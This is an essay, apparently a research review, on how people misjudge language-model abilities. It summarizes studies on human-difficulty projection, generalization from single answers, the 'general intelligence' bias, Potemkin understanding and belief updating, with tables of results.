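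The experiment tests what people believe, so it matters less that GPT-3.5 is long out of date. ChatGPT served only as a case in which human difficulty was a poor guide to AI performance. Human difficulty was a better guide for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which answered the same questions and did about 3 percentage points worse for every 10 points of difficulty. Participants expected a similar slope from ChatGPT, so the same predictions would have been too optimistic about Bard overall but about right on which questions it was more likely to get wrong.

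The study's age matters more because of its participants. In late 2023, only about a quarter of those who judged ChatGPT had ever used AI. People with more experience might be less likely to assume that what is hard for people is also hard for AI.

### All or nothing

If people believe that a single ability determines performance on every task, that belief affects which tasks they give to AI as well as how well they expect it to perform. Suppose a manager has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Human workers succeed on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, while an AI succeeds on 66% of both. The best arrangement is to give the easy tasks to people and the hard ones to the AI, but a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto AI can't settle on it. After seeing the AI succeed on 66% of the hard tasks, compared with the workers' 23%, the manager concludes that it has more ability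 than they do and must be better at the easy tasks too, and so gives it those as well.

The results on the easy tasks don't correct this mistake, because the manager looks for the single level of ability that best fits all the results. With the simplest curve that test designers use, this level implies 90% success on the easy tasks and 42% on the hard ones. Both are above the human rates, so the manager keeps using the AI for everything and treats its shortfall on the easy tasks as bad luck.

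The same reasoning can make people reject a useful AI. With that curve, only the sum of the two success rates matters. The workers' rates add up to 101, so an AI that succeeds at 60% of the hard tasks and 30% of the easy ones (a total of 90) would be rejected for both jobs, even though it is far better than people at the hard tasks.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this. They call a decision stable if it is best given what the manager believes, and if that belief is the best available fit to the results the decision produces. Under full projection, using AI for only one of the two types of task is never stable. Not using AI at all can always be stable, because a manager who never tries it gets no evidence against a low opinion of it. They also show that if AI improves gradually, projection first delays adoption and then leads people to adopt AI even for tasks where human workers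 are still better.

A manager who noticed an AI failing a third of the easy tasks might stop believing in a single ability. Dreyfuss and Raux's second experiment tested whether people do notice. Participants made 60 decisions, half on easy questions with a blue border and half on hard ones with a green border. Success rates were the same as in the example above. Each time, participants gave the question to a random person or to an AI, saw whether their choice succeeded, and earned three cents if it did. At the end, they chose a person or the AI for ten more questions of each colour, with more money at stake.

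Half the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The others saw it presented as a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to people. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black box to reduce projection.

| Final choice | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
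| AI for hard questions only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Even with Morgan, more than half the participants found the arrangement that full projection rules out. People can evidently learn an unusual pattern when someone sorts the tasks into two colours for them and shows them 60 results.

These figures come from the second of two samples. In the first, with 309 people, the black box also reduced full adoption but didn't lead more people to the best choice. Some participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the questions "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample. That is a reasonable fix, but the evidence for better choices comes from just 117 people, with a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. The fall in full adoption is more convincing because it appeared in both samples.

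### What human-like presentation changes

The black box may have worked simply by making the AI less impressive. Participants gave these estimates of success rates before and after the 60 decisions:

| Estimated success | Morgan: before | Morgan: after | Black box: before | Black box: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on easy questions | 89% | 71% | 75% | 61% |
| AI on hard questions | 79% | 70% | 63% | 65% |
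| People on easy questions | 75% | 72% | 74% | 69% |

By the end, neither group on average expected the AI to do much better on easy questions than on hard ones. On the easy questions, the Morgan group rated the AI almost as high as people, so using it for everything would have seemed nearly harmless, while the black-box group rated it eight points below people.

Dreyfuss and Raux reply that the effect on full adoption barely changed when they controlled for people's initial estimates. They also point out that, in the first sample, participants who rated Morgan highly on easy questions still tended to rate it highly on hard ones after all 60 decisions, while this link had almost disappeared for the black box. So a human-like presentation probably strengthens the belief in a single ability, but it also seems to raise people's opinion of the AI in general, and the experiment can't fully separate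 the two effects.

Conversation can have a similar general effect. In a study that In-Mind describes, people making numerical estimates gave ChatGPT's advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one.

This creates a problem for developers, since the features that make a chatbot pleasant to use may also lead people to expect it to make mistakes where a person would. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that simple disclaimers about how AI performance varies might help, though they didn't test any.

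### Mistakes that no person would make

Besides difficulty, people judge AI by whether a person could plausibly have made the same mistake. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to a stock of answers checked by people. The answers are good, but sometimes Dewey picks one that answers a different question. When a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Both replies are useless, but a person could plausibly misread the question and talk about installation, whereas hardly anyone would bring up baby food.

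For their third experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real failures like this one in Dewey's logs. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but they rated the misunderstanding behind one as much more reasonable than the misunderstanding behind the other. Another 905 current or expecting parents then saw three useful answers, followed by two failures that were either both reasonable or both unreasonable.

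Unreasonable failures reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. After reasonable failures, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% after unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, only about 15 people (3.3%) who had seen reasonable failures used Dewey, compared with about 6 (1.3%) who had seen unreasonable ones.

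Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so its quality can't explain the gap. Dreyfuss and Raux's claim that an unreasonable answer tells a user nothing extra is less certain. They argue that Dewey always gives the closest match by its own measure of similarity, which differs from a person's, so an answer that looks absurd to a user may be a near match by that measure. They don't report whether the kinds of question that produce absurd answers also produce more failures.

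The strange mistakes that lead some users to abandon a chatbot are also the easiest to catch, which may make them the safer kind of error. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice about baby food will notice the mistake.

### Expecting AI to choose as people do

People also project human preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices and then predict what an AI chatbot (GPT-4o) would choose on behalf of a human user. Participants earned money for accurate predictions. The choices have no correct answer, because the best option depends on preferences such as how much a person likes risk or cares about strangers.

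| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a risky gamble, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

On all nine problems, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was far closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In the gamble above, participants expected GPT-4o to take more risk than they did, but it took much less.

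Participants also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. For every 10 extra tokens that someone gave to the stranger, they expected GPT-4o to give about 3.5 more. They were all predicting the same system's response to the same instructions, so the differences between their predictions can't reflect anything about GPT-4o. Generous people also predicted more generosity on a new problem that they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

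A separate group of 300 participants predicted other people's choices. They projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate, presumably because those people did resemble them.

He and colleagues found no clear sign that experience helps. People who used generative AI at least two days a week projected about as much as others and predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately. This makes it less likely that Dreyfuss and Raux's results merely reflect their participants' inexperience with AI. But economic choices give less feedback than maths questions, because a user who dislikes the AI's choice may never find out how the alternatives would have turned out.

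Underestimating how much an AI differs from people can also leave users worse off when the AI improves. Suppose a busy user could make a rough choice that would be off by 5 tokens. An AI would be off by 40, but the user perceives only 15% of that error, or 6 tokens, and so doesn't delegate. A new version is off by 30, which the user perceives as 4.5, so the user delegates and ends up off by 30 instead of 5. He et al. prove that this can happen to anyone who underestimates the gap in this way, and 15% is typical of what they measured. Newer models may choose more like people, which would shrink the gap, but users would probably still expect an AI to choose as they would, since different users will still want different things.

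### A study that found no penalty

Research on simpler machines also suggests that failures on easy tasks are especially damaging. In 2006 Poornima Madhavan and colleagues reported that operators lost trust in automated aids that failed at tasks the operators could easily do themselves. In 2022 Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues found that people judged a predictive model to be less accurate when its errors were on tasks described as easy.

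In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same result for generative AI and preregistered this prediction before collecting the data. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to branching diagrams with seven boxes. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

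Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward whenever it produced the right one. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

More errors led to lower bids, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids differed little between failures on easy diagrams, which led to an average bid of $0.23, and failures on hard ones, which led to $0.25. That gap could easily be chance, but the standard error was about one cent, so the true difference could also be three cents, as large as the effect of seeing two more errors.

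People may change their beliefs without changing what they will pay, which could reconcile this result with the earlier findings. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the task, and failures on easy diagrams lowered these ratings significantly more than failures on hard ones. Bids are also a less precise measure of belief, because participants had to write the prompts themselves and their bids partly reflected confidence in their own skill. The only behaviour that Dreyfuss and Raux traced directly to odd errors was the parents' choice of a free link and the little use that followed. Nobody has yet shown that easy failures reduce paid use of an AI tool more than hard ones.

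The participants may also have learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams and succeeded on complex ones. All the failures were at the simple end of the scale, the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, and a summary of the results followed. Someone who noticed the pattern should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, which would leave their average bid about the same. Projection would instead lower their bids on everything. The average can't show which participants were doing what, but separate figures for simple and complex diagrams could. In Dreyfuss and Raux's first experiment, by contrast, people saw only one result, so they had no pattern to learn.

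Exposure to AI also seems to matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. This finding was exploratory and came from one part of the sample, but it would make sense if people who follow AI already know that it fails at simple things and aren't surprised. This explanation also fits the difference in timing, since Dreyfuss and Raux tested most of their participants in 2023 and 2024, when fewer people had heard about such failures.

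Anthis and colleagues suggest separating alignment from clarity, which earlier studies tended to mix. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of strengths and weaknesses matches what a user expected, and clarity is how sure the user is of that pattern. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it can do. Users need fewer examples to become sure of a tool that matches their expectations, but a surprising tool can become just as clear if its errors are easy to notice and understand.

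They propose testing this by hiding the pattern, for instance by making the tool fail at random or only when a label contains an unusual character. They expect that an unclear pattern would discourage people more than a surprising one. The pattern in their diagram tool was relatively easy to see because there was one kind of task and one kind of error. A general-purpose model has weak spots across thousands of tasks, and these can change with the next version, so its users are much less likely to learn the pattern before it goes out of date.

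## Which abilities people expect to go together

Dreyfuss and Raux's theory connects questions by how hard people find them, and each of their experiments covered only one subject. Users of a general-purpose model also have to guess from its performance in one subject how it will do in another. Someone who has seen it answer a college physics question may expect it to do elementary maths, but will probably conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured which questions people connect, without assuming why.

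### From one answer to the next

Suppose Ana wants to ask her model a question about metabolism, which we can call x. Before seeing any evidence, she gives the model a 70% chance of answering correctly. This is her prior belief, b(x). Then she sees the model get a chemistry question, x′, right and raises her estimate to 85%, her posterior belief, b(x | x′). The human generalization function is the rule that turns the question and answer she saw into this new belief. Her belief has changed by

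b(x | x′) − b(x) = 85% − 70% = 15 percentage points

In the simplest version of the framework, Ana uses the model for every question where her confidence in it exceeds some threshold. If her threshold is 80%, she is now confident enough to ask about metabolism because of the chemistry answer.

The threshold for using the model should depend on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a right answer gains Ana 1, a wrong one loses her c, and she thinks the model will be right with probability b. Her expected gain from using it is b − c(1 − b), which is positive when b is above c / (1 + c). If the harm from an error equals the benefit of a right answer, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, as it might be with bad medical advice, the threshold is 99%.

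### How a better model can do worse

Ana's beliefs make no difference to a model's score on an ordinary benchmark, because every model gets the same questions:

accuracy on a fixed test = Σ p(x) · t(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and p(x) is the share of the test that x makes up. In everyday use, people choose the questions:

accuracy in use = Σ h(x) · t(x)

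The share h(x) depends on what the user believes about the model. So accuracy in use can be low either because the model is weak or because the user gives it the wrong questions.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user correctly concludes that model 1 is good only for arithmetic. After seeing model 2 succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, the user assumes it can do all of mathematics, as a person with those skills could, and asks it all three kinds of question equally often.

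| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | right | right |
| Single-variable calculus | wrong | wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | wrong | right |
| Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each | 33% | 67% |
| What the user asks it | arithmetic only | all three |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

Model 2 can answer every question that model 1 can and more, but its accuracy in use is lower. It can still be more useful. If the user has 30 questions of each kind, model 1 gives 30 right answers and leaves the user to answer the other 60, while model 2 gives 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The two models are equally useful if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. Model 1 is better only if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

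Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal like this is possible for any two models where one answers everything the other can, as long as the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. It happens if a user asks the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. Fixed tests therefore can't rule out such a reversal, but the proof doesn't show whether real people choose their questions this badly.

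### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments in an online survey to find out how people generalize. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. MMLU covers school and professional subjects such as chemistry and law, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks meant to be difficult for language models.

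Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind. A right answer about a TV sitcom, for example, has little effect on how well people expect a model to do arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, then showed participants more pairs of that kind.

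They also used BERT to estimate the effect of right and wrong answers on 10,000 random pairs. The average predicted chance of a belief change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, since BERT was trained on a sample rich in belief changes, but the difference matches a pattern in the participants' judgments. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour is unlikely to affect people's expectations on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer is more likely to lower them. One participant who changed their mind wrote that the model "had a problem with an easy question", which is the reasoning that human projection predicts.

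BERT predicted belief changes fairly well, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.81. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, it ranked the first as more likely to have done so about 81% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the program knows | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whether the first answer was right | 0.60 |
| The same, and whether both questions come from the same task | 0.69 |
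| The same first fact, and the text of both questions (BERT) | 0.81 |

People's generalizations are therefore often similar, and they extend across subjects as well as within them. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry is likely to change whether people expect a correct answer about metabolism, even though that question comes from a different field.

BERT's score of 0.81 may overstate how well it predicts people's judgments, because the researchers drew the test pairs from the two extremes of earlier BERT predictions, where the answers should be easiest to predict. GPT-4 scored 0.64, but it was given only ten example judgments, compared with BERT's 18,480. The gap is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that larger models lose some of the information needed to predict how people generalize.

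### Whether stronger models mislead people more

The most striking claim in the paper is that people can overestimate stronger models more when errors are costly. To test it, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well a user's beliefs would match their actual answers. When the model is right, the user's belief b counts towards the score. When it is wrong, the user's doubt, 1 − b, counts instead, multiplied by the cost of an error. They then divide the total by the highest possible one. These are the results for four of the models:

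| | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best. The reversal therefore depends on a very high threshold. The gap between the best and worst scores is also only 0.013 at 99%, compared with 0.103 at 50%. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the table gives no margins of error.

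GPT-4's lead at 50% may also have little to do with how well people understand it. A user who gave any model a 61% chance of answering each question correctly would score 0.48 with a model that is right 40% of the time and 0.57 with one that is right 80% of the time.

At 99%, wrong answers carry nearly all the weight, so the score is roughly the user's average doubt about answers that turned out to be wrong. The scores imply that users gave GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca's. A simple explanation for this kind of gap is that GPT-4 gets more of the first questions right, which makes users more confident about its answers to related questions, including the ones it then gets wrong. This would probably happen with any more accurate model unless its errors fell where people expected them.

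The formula doesn't apply the threshold to individual decisions either. A cautious user who required 99% confidence but had only 62% wouldn't use the model for that question, so the error would do no harm.

The beliefs in this test were also simulated. BERT predicted whether a person would change their mind, and the researchers filled in the new belief from survey averages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that matching some human data can't guarantee that simulated responses are free of systematic bias elsewhere. That paper is about language models that stand in for survey participants, whereas BERT was trained on thousands of real judgments about this exact task. Still, an error of one or two points would be enough to reorder the models at 99%.

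A smaller test in the same paper used real beliefs. Participants saw answers to high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, knowing that these came from either people or AI systems but not which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, or expected it to be wrong, they were correct more often if a person had given it. Their attitudes to AI can't explain the difference, because they didn't know who had answered. People's right and wrong answers must have been easier to generalize from. The test covered only two subjects and used answers from 15 people.

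The survey also showed some clear failures of generalization. Llama-2 correctly identified which position Claire ended up playing after a series of swaps in a football match. Participants became more confident that it could do the same for Alice in a nearly identical puzzle, but it couldn't. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but couldn't identify which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong.

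### One intelligence or several

People in that survey saw only one answer before they revised their beliefs. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave people much more evidence in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, who was either an "AI system" or another person. Two-thirds then learned the actual scores.

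On average, participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Feedback reduced these expectations, but even after 16 sets, participants rated a good AI partner about 0.6 points above a human partner who was roughly as accurate.

The researchers then estimated how strongly participants expected a partner's skill at one of the four topics to correlate with skill at the others. Participants expected much higher correlations for the AI than for a person, even though the actual scores of the AI and people varied across topics in nearly the same way. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

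The tendency to revise estimates for different topics together was clearest among participants with a weak AI partner. After the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though their estimates for maths and video games were already too low. By the end they had learned to rate the topics differently, but they still underestimated the gap between the AI's best and worst topics.

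This AI was rather artificial. Kelly and colleagues matched its scores to those of people by picking a language model separately for each topic, so the "system" that participants judged had a human pattern of strengths by design. Participants were wrong to expect its abilities to be so closely linked, but they might be right to expect this of a single real model.

### How closely abilities are linked across models

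Benchmark scores seem to support the idea of a single ability, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

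Other researchers have looked for a single factor behind all the scores, much as psychologists do with intelligence tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for people at 40% to 60%. By this measure, AI models' abilities are more closely linked than people's, so Kelly and colleagues' participants may have been right about AI in general.

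These figures describe differences between models, but most users need to know where the one model they have will fail. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% in maths, and 10%, 20% and 30% at reading clocks. The correlation between the two scores is 1, yet anyone who saw the best model succeed at maths and trusted it to read a clock would usually get a wrong answer.

Comparing old models with new ones also inflates the correlations. Epoch AI warns that some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank those in the same order. Among models of similar age, the correlations may be weakening. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models began to reason before answering. The second figure comes from four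 models, so Krakauer treats the change as suggestive.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers why models' benchmark scores are correlated. Models might have one deep ability that improves everything, or developers might be training them separately for every skill that customers want. Either would produce similar results. The essay finds one large general factor and a much smaller one that mostly separates Claude models from the rest. At the time, Claude models were good at carrying out tasks with software tools but comparatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The author takes this as modest evidence for separate training, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. If that is right, good scores on popular benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on unusual tasks that no developer has trained for.

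In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an AI judge compared records of models at work. Records from tasks for AI agents predicted ability in maths and science about as well as records from those subjects did, but records from maths and science predicted ability on agent tasks no better than a simple baseline. This may be because a long job draws on more skills than a single exam question. Nobody has tested whether people watching the same work would draw the right conclusions from it.

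### Variation within a subject

People make their strongest inferences between tasks that look closely related, and even these can be wrong. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) analysed over 80 models and found that abilities people regard as similar, such as reasoning about a text and common-sense reasoning, don't necessarily go together in AI. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) found that an individual model's ability to come up with ideas also varies across scientific fields.

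Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, measured this kind of variation on 31 data tables on subjects such as medicine and finance. They hid one column at a time and had a model predict it from the others. GPT-4o-mini's performance often ranged from worse than guessing to excellent within a single table. Only 19% of the variation was between tables, and the rest was between columns of the same table. For a small Llama model, about 13% was between tables. A hospital that checked how well such a model predicted one thing about its patients would learn little about how well it predicted another.

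Much of this is because some columns are hard for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a conventional program trained on the correct answers, the share of the variation that was between tables rose to 53%. So the model did have something like expertise in certain subjects. A user deciding whether to rely on a prediction cares more about the unadjusted result, because a bad prediction is no more useful when the column is hard to predict.

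### Defining a concept and using it

The link between explaining an idea and applying it is even closer. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that exams rely on this link. An examiner can ask a few questions and infer the rest because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The researchers call a set of questions a "keystone" if only a person who understands the concept would get them right. If a model can misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, it could answer the keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

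They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then checked how often a model that had given a correct definition went on to misuse the concept:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
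| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it is or isn't an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first reported rate is double the share of wrong answers, so that guessing on a yes-or-no question would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that the lines didn't rhyme.

These results would be more convincing with human scores for comparison, because plenty of students can also recite a definition and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the full set of questions. They also tried a stricter initial test, which required the model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, but this improved its later answers only modestly. A user who asks a model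 a few more questions may therefore not be much safer.

The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. Two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the other models at applying the concepts it had defined, so consistent answers aren't necessarily correct.

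Later work has found similar gaps, though not everywhere. *CORE* (2025) found that models that had just failed a maths exercise could usually still state the concept behind it accurately. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use that to answer questions about the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. On another, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at the applied questions. The size of the gap therefore depends on the test, and 72 points shouldn't be taken as typical. Part of the gap could also be closed, so the models had some ability that the original prompts didn't bring out.

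### Current models

Most of the models in these studies are now old. The best recent evidence on whether one success predicts the next comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind exam of simple questions. It has 136 families of four closely related prompts, such as asking how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models and used the results to calculate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each prompt in a family four times.

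The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and on average they would get all 16 answers right in 85.8% of families. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models' errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families. In most of the others, a right answer to one version is good evidence that the model can handle the rest, as Llama-2's users expected in the football puzzle.

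Cheaper models are much less dependable. One of those tested would get all 16 answers right in only 18.6% of families, but at least one right in nearly all of them. Someone who tries such a model once and sees it succeed could easily overestimate it.

The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at simple questions in general, because its writers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong and on which a failure would look absurd. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, less than the best models. In 86 of the 136 families, all four people who tried a prompt got it right. Nobody gave the same person all four versions several times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

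Questions with images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. If that pattern lasts, users should learn it fairly easily, since anyone can tell whether a question involves a picture.

No one seems to have repeated Vafa and colleagues' survey with a model from 2026. People may infer much the same things from an answer as they did in 2024, because the survey never named a model, but current models get different questions wrong. The question families in Google DeepMind's exam would suit a new survey. Researchers could show people a model's answer to one version of a question, ask how likely the model is to get the next version right, and compare their estimates with the model's results.

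## How beliefs change as people see more answers

A wrong idea of what a model can do matters less if using the model soon corrects it. Whether that happens depends on how firmly the user held the idea, how much each new answer changes it, and whether the user ever finds out which answers were right. Even accurate beliefs that a user has learned from experience can become wrong if the developer replaces the model.

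### Counting successes and failures

Bayes' rule takes a simple form when every answer is either right or wrong. A prior then works like a record of imaginary answers, a of them right and b of them wrong, and the user expects the model to succeed with probability a / (a + b). After s real successes and f real failures, the posterior is

(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Suppose Ana has used a model to edit her writing and now asks it to plan trips. Her prior is equivalent to 8 successes and 2 failures, or an 80% success rate. The model gets 5 trips right and 5 wrong, so her posterior should be (8 + 5) / 20, or 65%. The table shows the estimates other users would reach after the same ten trips.

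| User | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prior worth 8 successes and 2 failures | 80% | 65% |
| The same prior, but moves only half as far | 80% | 72.5% |
| Prior worth 80 successes and 20 failures | 80% | 77% |
| Starts afresh, with 1 success and 1 failure | 50% | 50% |

The first and third users start with the same estimate, but the third user's has ten times as much imaginary evidence behind it, so it hardly changes. The last user's 50% matches the observed success rate, but ten trips is a small sample. A model that is right 65% of the time would do this badly about one time in four. Keeping some of the old belief is therefore reasonable if skill at editing is any guide to skill at planning trips.

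### What people carry from one task to the next

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people start afresh with each new task. Their 240 participants worked with the same simulated AI assistant on three tasks. It was right 30% of the time when spotting grammar errors, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. In every round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, learned the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

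Participants carried some of their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. A participant whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this could be because certain people are optimistic about AI throughout. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting belief, as long as the analysis left out participants' stated beliefs. Because the random order determined that accuracy, people must have been carrying over something they had seen.

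Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error. That seems too strict for real models, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In this experiment, though, carry-over pushed expectations in the wrong direction. Someone who had just watched the AI score 30% would next see it score 60% or 90%, an average of 75%, while someone who had just seen 90% would next see an average of 45%. Participants had no way of knowing this.

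To measure updating within a task, the researchers first estimated how firm each participant's prior was by asking what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Someone who starts at 80% and would move to 82% after a right answer or 73% after a wrong one has a prior as firm as one based on about ten answers. Over the rounds, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. This benchmark was based on participants' own predictions, so they also reacted less than they had implied they would.

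These beliefs affected whether people handed a question to the AI. A 10-point increase in belief in the AI raised the odds of doing so by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The researchers conclude that belief about the AI is the main driver. Its effect was larger, but the difference between the two effects is small compared with the margins of error.

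Scripting the AI's answers let the researchers set its accuracy exactly, but it made the experiment unlike normal use in several ways. The errors fell at random within each task, so participants had no pattern to discover, whereas a real model might handle train journeys well and flight connections badly. Participants could not rephrase a question or ask for a correction. They also found out the right answer every time, which probably made learning easier than usual. In the grammar task, each sentence was either correct or incorrect, so 30% accuracy was worse than guessing, which would be odd for a real assistant.

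### Not moving and moving too little

Average beliefs can hide differences in how people react. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 80% and should move to 65%. If Ana stays at 80% and Ben moves to 65%, their average is 72.5%, the same as if each had moved half as far as they should. Seeing more answers would eventually correct two people who move too slowly, but it would never correct Ana if she doesn't react at all.

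Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed the same data to separate how often participants changed their beliefs from how much they changed them. Participants reported exactly the same belief as before after 67.3% of rounds. Overall, their beliefs moved 0.49 times as far as Bayesian updating would imply, but the figure was 0.95 among the reports that changed.

The second figure doesn't prove that people who react are good Bayesians, because counting only the reports that changed tends to pick out the large changes. People may also learn something without changing their report. If Ana's belief is at 80%, with a prior worth ten answers, one more success should raise it by less than two points, and someone who thinks in steps of five or ten would leave the slider where it was. A failure should lower it by seven points, which is harder to ignore. Participants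 were more likely to change their report when the result was further from what they had expected.

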